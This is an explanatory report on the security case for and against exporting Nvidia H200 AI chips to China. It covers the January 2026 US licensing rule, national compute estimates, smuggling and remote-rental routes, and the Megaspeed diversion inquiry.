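# Security risks of exporting AI chips to a rival state: government power, society and misuse by state-linked firms

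## What are AI chips, and what may be sold to China now?

AI chips are processors that do the calculations for artificial intelligence models, mostly in data centres. They are ordinary commercial goods, but the same chip that runs a shopping assistant can also sort satellite images for an army or match faces for a police force. Their export has therefore become a security issue, above all between the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and China, whose companies want to buy them. The US government began restricting the trade in 2022 and partly reopened it in January 2026. Most of the current dispute is about one chip, the H200, from the American company Nvidia.

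### What the chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip does a huge number at once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that this makes the chip well suited to AI. AI chips developed from the graphics chips used for video games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's graphics chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph, and Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI.

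Training is the calculation that creates a model. The chips run text or images through the model, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer trains a given model once or a few times, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

Raw speed is only part of what makes a chip good at either job, because the parameters sit in memory and have to travel to the part of the chip that calculates. Take a language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, which fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one word or piece of a word, the chip has to read more or less all of them. The H200's memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second, so one pass takes about 15 thousandths of a second and a single user can get at most some 68 word-pieces a second. Nvidia's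 older H100 calculates exactly as fast, but its memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second and the ceiling drops to about 48. (Operators get far more out of both by serving many users on each pass.)

Links between chips matter for a similar reason. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and training them spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle until those results arrive.

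US export rules measure a chip's arithmetic speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same TPP. The rules multiply by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower the figure by quoting a different number format. TPP does not cover memory or the links between chips, so regulators have had to deal with those separately.

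| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both limits of the January 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on AI chips for China in October 2022. These covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that were as fast at arithmetic but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, made TPP the main measure and extended the controls to companies headquartered in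 China, wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's TPP but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, so it was weak for training but still useful for inference.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries could have bought up to a quota, and China and other states under a US arms embargo would have been barred from buying them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, but the controls on China stayed in place.

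The US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April that same year, reversed the decision in July, and in August struck a deal under which Nvidia would hand over 15% of its revenue from those sales. Little came of the deal, as Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over possible hidden access to the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the decision, and he still argues in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

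### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into regulation with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. Until then, officials reviewed applications to ship such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse them. They now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions, and they can still refuse.

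The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country still faces the presumption of denial, as does anyone who wants to send them on to China from abroad. On paper, Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, can therefore get an H200 more easily for Hangzhou than for Kuala Lumpur. The restriction to direct exports also lets the US government collect its 25% as an import tariff, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the chips must enter the United States before they can be exported to China. The government may have chosen this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

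*Performance.* A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Both limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which BIS gives as an example alongside the H200. The exporter must declare the speed of the chip's links, but BIS set no limit on it.

*The 50% cap.* Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip for use in the United States. The rule's preamble describes this as a share of shipments, but the binding text measures it in total TPP, from the day the chip first went on sale to American customers to the date of the application. The allowance is therefore based on several years of past American purchases, and can be large even when hardly any American customer still orders the chip. Although the rule does not state this, the cap also excludes any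 chip that Nvidia designs for China and does not sell in the United States, such as the H20.

*American supply.* The exporter must certify that no shipment to China will delay an order from a US customer for any of its advanced chips, and that the sale will not divert factory capacity from making chips of similar or higher grade for American users. This promise is hard to keep because only a few companies can make such chips, the memory they need is scarce, and TSMC makes Nvidia's older and newer generations on closely related production lines.

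*Barred users.* The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or be used for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The US definition of a military end user also includes national police forces. Organisations on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties under special restrictions, may not take part in the transaction. None of these parties may use the chips over a network either.

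*Customer screening.* The buyer must describe how it checks its own customers and how it guards the building. The exporter must give BIS a list of everyone expected to rent the chips remotely who is located in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places, or whose parent company is headquartered in one of them. A buyer that runs a cloud service must also promise not to give the parameters of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) that it trained on licensed H200s. Several likely buyers regularly publish open-weight models, but the rule does not mention the practice.

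*Testing.* Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch.

Some of these safeguards are much easier to check than others. A laboratory can establish what a chip is, but to establish who uses it a year later in a data centre in China, the rule relies on certificates from the seller, which are based on the buyer's descriptions. BIS promises to confirm the certificates routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule contains no schedule of inspections. Much therefore depends on how closely officials read each application. Discouragingly, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that, according to three people with knowledge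 of the matter, Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### What China actually bought

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok owner ByteDance, but deliveries were slow. Kessler told Congress in mid-July 2026 that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

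By then the Chinese government was the obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and every large H200 order takes business from Huawei or another domestic chipmaker. But Chinese companies are short of computing power and want the chips. Beijing settled on admitting a few at a time. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August under individual import licences, while most of each buyer's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That allowance is apparently up to 100,000 chips, so if all ten buyers have the same ceiling, the US licences cover as many as a million. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions kept it from selling everything its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on H200 products in the first half of its financial year.

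Sales then picked up briefly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was a little over 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia announced for the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had none in its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

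About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with the sales figures. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for about 80,000, which roughly fits the separate report that several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Either Nvidia or its partners still own most of the stock in Hong Kong, or one of the numbers is wrong. If the report is right, the chips would already have passed the American checks, because US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. They could then be in use within weeks of Beijing approving their import.

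### The bills before Congress

Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision away from the executive. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire (2026), who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden and favours tight controls, expected three measures to pass by the end of the year, on top of a BIS rule of November 2026 that restricts China's remote access to chips it may not buy. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the ban on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The MATCH Act, in the form McGuire described, would end exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the most advanced chipmaking equipment that China can still buy.

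On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that it would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require companies to track their chips to hinder smuggling, and push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. McGuire told them that the bill included the Blackwell ban and a version of the MATCH Act that was weaker than the original but would still cut off several important tools. None of this was law at the time of their report, though the House could vote within days. The Blackwell ban would not change the rules for the H200, and Blackwell chips such as the B200 already exceed both limits of the January rule.

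### State capability and harm to people

Arguments over these sales mix two dangers that need separate names. *State capability* means what a government's armed forces, intelligence services and police can do. The danger is that imported chips let a rival do more, or do it sooner, than other states can safely match. *Harm to people and institutions* means injury to particular people and the institutions they rely on, such as a dissident whom the police find through a camera network, a company whose designs hackers steal, or a newspaper or election office that has to counter forgeries.

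Capability and harm can grow independently. A navy that plans its patrols better has gained capability but may never hurt anybody. A fraud gang or a provincial police bureau can ruin lives with a few rented chips, too few to affect any military balance. The evidence also differs, since analysts usually have to infer capability from procurement records, research papers and chip counts, while victims can often describe the harm.

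The January rule deals mainly with state capability. BIS says its conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from outgrowing America's, and the rule forbids military use and use in weapons programmes. No condition explicitly forbids use for surveillance, censorship or fraud, although the Entity List restricts exports to several Chinese surveillance companies that the Commerce Department listed over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

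## Why does the number of chips matter so much?

A state can do some dangerous things with eight AI chips and others only with hundreds of thousands. Export limits will almost never keep eight chips out of a country, so they matter mainly for the uses that need many chips. A large national stock of chips lets a country train models that rival the best in the world, run many research experiments at once, and run a very large number of copies of a finished model.

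### Jobs for a few chips

American laboratories designed the nuclear warheads in today's US stockpile on computers that did at most a few billion calculations a second. One H200 chip does tens of trillions, even at the high numerical precision that such simulations need. More chips would let weapons designers test more variants in finer detail, but a lack of AI chips will not stop a country from simulating a weapon.

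Building a model that picks out ships or vehicles in satellite pictures also takes little computing power, because a developer can adapt a published model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the hardware used for several language models, which differs enormously from one model to another.

| Job | Chips | Chip-hours | Time (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 9-billion-parameter model to South-East Asian languages | 8 H100 | 1,350 | 1 week |
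| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to the same languages | 64 H200 and 128 H100 | 76,000 | 3–4 weeks |
| Improving the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 512 H800 | 258,000 | 3 weeks |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | 2,048 H800 | 2.8 million | 8 weeks |
| Training the Swiss model Apertus-70B from scratch | 4,096 H200 | 6 million | 9 weeks |

A targeting model belongs near the top of this table. An army that wants one can borrow the chips from a university, buy them from a smuggler or rent them for a week.

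### The DeepSeek example

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American models of the time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its final training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips. The main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion word-pieces of text, took 2.664 million hours. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours on teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 on final tuning.

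DeepSeek's 2,788,000 chip-hours of work took about 57 days on 2,048 chips (2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 = 1,361 hours). The same work would have taken 318 years on one chip and about 19 months on 200. Dividing it among a million chips gives two hours and 47 minutes, but no operator could get near that.

Adding chips speeds up training only up to a point, because training happens in steps. At each step, the chips split up a batch of text, calculate how the parameters should change, and pool their results before the next step can start. If a batch holds 60 million word-pieces, DeepSeek's main training stage takes about 250,000 steps of 19 seconds, and each of its 2,048 chips handles about 29,000 word-pieces per step. With a million chips, each would handle 60 word-pieces, and to speed up training in proportion, each step would have to finish in under 0.04 seconds. Exchanging results across a million machines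 would probably take longer than that by itself. Bigger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves each adjustment. Larger clusters also have more frequent breakdowns. If a chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 2,048 loses one about every 21 hours, and a cluster of a million loses one every two or three minutes.

So a country with a million chips would train a far larger model, or split the chips into 488 clusters like DeepSeek's and run a separate job on each at the same time, rather than train a model of this size faster.

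Researchers would have many uses for those clusters, because the 2.788 million hours cover only the final run. They leave out the small-scale trials of different designs, the tests of which data to use, and the runs that crashed or led nowhere. The well-known price of $5.6 million leaves out this work too, because it is those hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A laboratory that had only 2,048 chips for 57 days would have had to get every design decision right the first time.

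### Does better software make chips less important?

People who argue that clever engineering can replace chips usually cite DeepSeek-V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1-405B, a model from the American company Meta. Llama performed no better, but it took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and used a better chip, the H100. The paper concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress in the countries they target.

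The conclusion is fair, but DeepSeek-V3's design explains most of the saving. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word-piece, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion, which is also about eleven times as many. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training compute to DeepSeek's design and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported figure. DeepSeek had found a design that needs less compute, and the usual relation between model size, data and compute still held.

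According to research cited in *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that continues, a country could match today's best model in two years with an eighth of the compute. But the leading companies use the same improvements and also keep making their training runs bigger. Egan, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Training it took an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly 200 times DeepSeek-V3's total, and xAI had a cluster of 200,000 chips to do it. At DeepSeek's pace per chip, 2,048 chips would need about 31 years to train Grok 4, and a million chips would need a little over three weeks if they worked together perfectly.

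Better software therefore lets a country with few chips build models that are some way behind the best. How much this lag matters depends on the use. An older model may be good enough for sorting intercepted messages, but it is much less useful for finding flaws in software that the other side has already checked with a newer model.

### Why inference matters more and more

Early arguments about chips were mostly about training. Inference has since become at least as important, partly because newer models do better when they work through a problem at length before answering, and generating that intermediate text takes compute. The other reason is the spread of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and testing a program. Each agent uses a share of a chip for as long as its task lasts.

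If eight H200s can run 100 agents at a time, 400 chips can run 5,000 and a million chips can run 12.5 million. Two users may have downloaded the same free model, but the one with 400 chips can run as many agents as a large ministry has staff, while the one with a million can run as many as a medium-sized country has workers. If some of those agents do AI research, the chips also help to produce the next model. Egan describes a loop in which the companies with the most compute run the most experiments, build better models and use them to improve the following generation.

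Watching a whole population is also inference, and some of it needs surprisingly few chips. If a billion people each send 50 messages a day of 20 word-pieces, that makes a trillion word-pieces a day. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion calculations to process each one, so an H200 running at 40% of its top speed can process nearly 490 million a day. About 2,000 chips could process all the messages, which is the size of the cluster DeepSeek trained on. Video needs far more. Using the same model to process one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras would take about 440,000 chips, if a frame counted as 250 word-pieces. Police forces can match faces with far smaller models, so they need that many chips only if they want a model to identify what people in the pictures are doing.

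The hardware is changing in the same direction. *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw calculating capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents includes memory and the links between chips, which have improved faster than arithmetic speed.

### How much compute does each country have?

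Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, so one H200 counts as one H100. By about the end of 2025, the world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), or 20 million according to Epoch AI's count of the leading designers' chips.

Estimates of China's share run from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips each designer sold among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, and the five largest American data-centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. The Chinese figure includes Huawei's chips but leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

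Epoch AI has also tracked the chips through customs records, which is possible because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own production. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that opposes the H200 sales, estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

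The broadest count is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and compute rented abroad, and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of the world's 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%.

Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined evidence from indictments with reports on China's grey market. Its median estimate was that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the compute inside China. An earlier CNAS model (2025), which extrapolated from known cases, put smuggled chips at 1% to 30% of China's inference capacity in 2024, with a median of 6%. In the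 newest estimate, *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, that would be around a million H100s. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the estimate and has published only part of it.

Counting data centres one by one gives a much lower figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because outsiders can verify only some of the sites.

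All the shares based on arithmetic speed ignore memory speed, which can limit inference. By Epoch AI's figures, China legally imported about $18 billion worth of H20s. These count as only 220,000 H100-equivalents because each has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, which implies nearly 1.5 million chips. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, so for work limited by memory speed, those chips are worth roughly 1.7 million H100s. China's capacity to run agents may therefore be considerably closer to America's than the usual figures suggest, although it would still be far behind.

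### What would a million H200s change?

CNAS has estimated that Nvidia sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so the 50% cap in the January rule would allow exports of about a million to China. The licences already granted may cover a similar number. The cap applies to each product separately, so the H100 and AMD's MI325X would have their own allowances.

When President Trump announced the sales, McGuire considered a larger figure. He calculated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that 3 million H200s in 2026 would at least triple the compute China could add at home that year. He based that figure on the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the controls, so it is a guess about demand, and it is well above what the cap would allow for the H200. CNAS estimated that 900,000 H200s from Nvidia would be enough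 to more than triple the total, because it expected Huawei to make the equivalent of only 390,000 in 2026. On that estimate, McGuire's 3 million would increase China's new compute almost ninefold.

The effect on China's share of the world's compute is smaller. The table adds the exports to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| What counts as Chinese compute | Without the exports | With 1 million H200s | With 3 million H200s |
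|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally (Epoch AI) | 5–6% | 10% | 18% |
| The same plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 9% (7–14%) | 13% (11–18%) | 21% (19–25%) |
| Everything Chinese users can reach, including rented compute (ChinaTalk) | 14% (9–24%) | 18% (13–28%) | 25% (21–34%) |

A million H200s would lower the American share from 75% to about 71%. The share would fall slightly further if chips for China replaced chips for American buyers, as the Institute for Progress argues they do. It points out that factories are short of every main input, so the 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made for China by the time the institute wrote probably used capacity that would otherwise have gone to the United States.

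These shares will soon be out of date because the world's stock of AI chips is growing very fast. If it roughly triples in a year, a million H200s would fall from 5% of the stock to less than 2%. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making its AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Exports would therefore have to continue and grow for China to catch up in total compute, though a single large delivery would still be very useful to the companies that received it. Nvidia's actual sales to China so far, perhaps 80,000 chips in the autumn quarter, are well under 1% of the world's stock by any of these counts.

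The exported chips don't have to be the best, either. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the new policy cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A buyer can make up for a 3.54-fold gap by using three or four chips in place of one, though this takes more electricity and more links between chips. Making up for a 23.6-fold gap this way is hardly practical for a large cluster.

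### From computing power to state power

McGuire argues that China lacks only chips, because it matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If so, each extra chip is worth more to China than to a country that is short of several things. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise contrasts China's many AI engineers and cheap models with America's lead in compute.

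Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. A million H200s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Putting the chips to good use may be harder. In a second article under the same title, ChinaTalk estimated from how much AI people in China use that this requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, including 128,000 for training and research. To reach 2.8 million, one has to assume that, on average, only 20% of the chips are in use, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet switched on.

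If that assumption is right, China can get more compute more cheaply by using its existing chips more than by buying new ones. Raising use from 20% to 30% would put another 280,000 chips to work, as many as importing 1.4 million H200s and using them at the current 20% rate. But if China really has far fewer than 2.8 million chips, they are already in use and its companies would use new ones at once. The long campaign by Chinese companies for permission to buy H200s fits the second possibility better, though some companies could be desperate for chips even while provincial data centres are half empty.

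Data and staff limit some uses of AI more than others. A navy that wants to recognise submarines by their sound needs recordings of those submarines, and simulated recordings made with more chips can only partly replace them. A police force with a million cameras already has the data and may lack only the compute to search it. Both need engineers to keep the machines running and officials who act on the results. AI agents can do some of the engineers' work, so a large stock of chips somewhat eases a shortage of engineers, but it cannot make commanders trust the system's recommendations.

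The location of the chips also matters, because training frontier models requires a great many chips in one place or closely linked, and China's are scattered. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Inference is much easier to spread over many sites, so having scattered chips is less of a handicap for running agents or analysing surveillance data than for training a new model.

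## How do chips reach users whom the rules exclude?

The company that sells an AI chip usually deals only with the first buyer. The chip may then pass through a distributor, a server maker and a data-centre operator before anyone uses it, and the user may be in a different country from the chip. Export controls can fail at each handover, through anything from smuggling to rentals that were legal until November 2026.

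### Smuggling through resellers

A typical deal starts with a broker in China who has a customer for some servers. The broker finds a company abroad to order them, and that company tells the distributor that it will use the servers itself. Once they arrive, the company sends them on to China under a false description. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites interviews in which Chinese sellers described using several distributors and overseas shell companies, and labelling shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip including its share of the server. In 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States and arrived within weeks, so supplies cannot have been very tight.

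Chips can reach excluded users when sellers fail to check their customers properly. US law gives sellers little reason to ask many questions, because a company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company without proving that it knew it was breaking the rules, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. BIS also has few people to carry out its own investigations. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia. They calculate that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget.

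### How many chips do smugglers move?

The CNAS estimate of China's smuggled computing power comes from Grunewald and Fist's working paper, which put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They started from cases that six news outlets had reported, allowed for doubt about the reports, and extrapolated to unreported cases. The extrapolation is the weak step, because nobody knows what share of smuggling cases journalists find.

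As a rough cross-check, the two researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. But sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several can advertise the same ones.

Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's median estimate is a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, and the SemiAnalysis figure comes to about a million. If the CNAS and Epoch AI medians are both about right, smugglers moved several times as many chips in 2025 as in 2024. But the estimates are partly based on the same reported cases, so they do not confirm one another.

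Prosecutions give a much lower figure. Prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations in connection with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). At $50,000 a chip, $2 billion would be 40,000 chips. This figure rests on allegations and excludes smugglers who have not been caught.

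### Subsidiaries and shell companies

Under the October 2023 controls, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same rule as Alibaba in Hangzhou, so a seller has to find out who ultimately owns its customer. Company registers often show only who holds the shares on paper. If a Chinese group sets up a company in Malaysia in a local person's name, its documents can look like those of a real Malaysian start-up.

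A sale from one American address to another is not an export, so it needs no export licence. McGuire calls this a loophole because it lets a Chinese-owned server maker in California buy AI chips without one. The export rules apply when the servers leave the country, but by then the customer abroad may look like a local company.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips over a network without importing them. BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. A company that could not legally buy B200s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

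The rules restricted the exporter of the chips more than the renter. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* describes an earlier BIS policy statement under which an exporter could need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train AI for Chinese customers. An exporter that did not ask about the company's customers would not know this.

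### Transfer after a lawful sale

H200s licensed for export to China could reach excluded users there. The January rule bars military users from using them, even over a network, but the approved buyer runs the data centre and keeps the customer records. It could unknowingly rent chips to a front company, or move some servers to another site. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and a US–China agreement limit what BIS can investigate inside the country. The chips licensed for China are therefore the hardest for the United States to check.

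Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the same weakness in chip controls generally. The controls depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep barred users off cloud services, but they provide no way to do any of this.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. American officials suspect it of passing chips to China, which it denies. No charges were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

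Three weeks after BIS extended its controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred ownership of Megaspeed to a newly registered Singapore company. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire, who takes these dates from the New York Times, adds that Megaspeed had no customers at the time, no experience of running data centres and only $5.7 million in cash at the end of the year. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the owners were responding to the new rule. Because Megaspeed was now a Singapore company on paper, suppliers shipped chips to it without a licence.

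*Financing.* Alibaba became Megaspeed's anchor customer, a large early client whose commitment helps a young company raise money. Corporate records show that in June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, as security for its obligations (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, has alleged that Alibaba financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex with billions of dollars.

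Reuters then obtained Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Two entries for Apex record $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million a system, roughly the price of an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were those racks, Apex was putting up about the full price of hardware it was only going to rent, which fits Culper's allegation.

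On that reading, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips, or some 170,000 H100-equivalents. That is about twice what Nvidia seems to have sold to China under licence in the autumn quarter. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, notes that the totals include overlapping deals and that Reuters could not establish which ones went ahead. The records name no end users and contain no evidence that hardware reached China.

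One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server company that Washington blacklisted in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. Megaspeed's records include an $804 million order placed with Aivres for systems with Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell model. Nvidia now says that it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

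The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Nvidia's list could stop only Nvidia's own sales, and McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres.

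The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) refers to reports that the Commerce Department then paused its inquiry and put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

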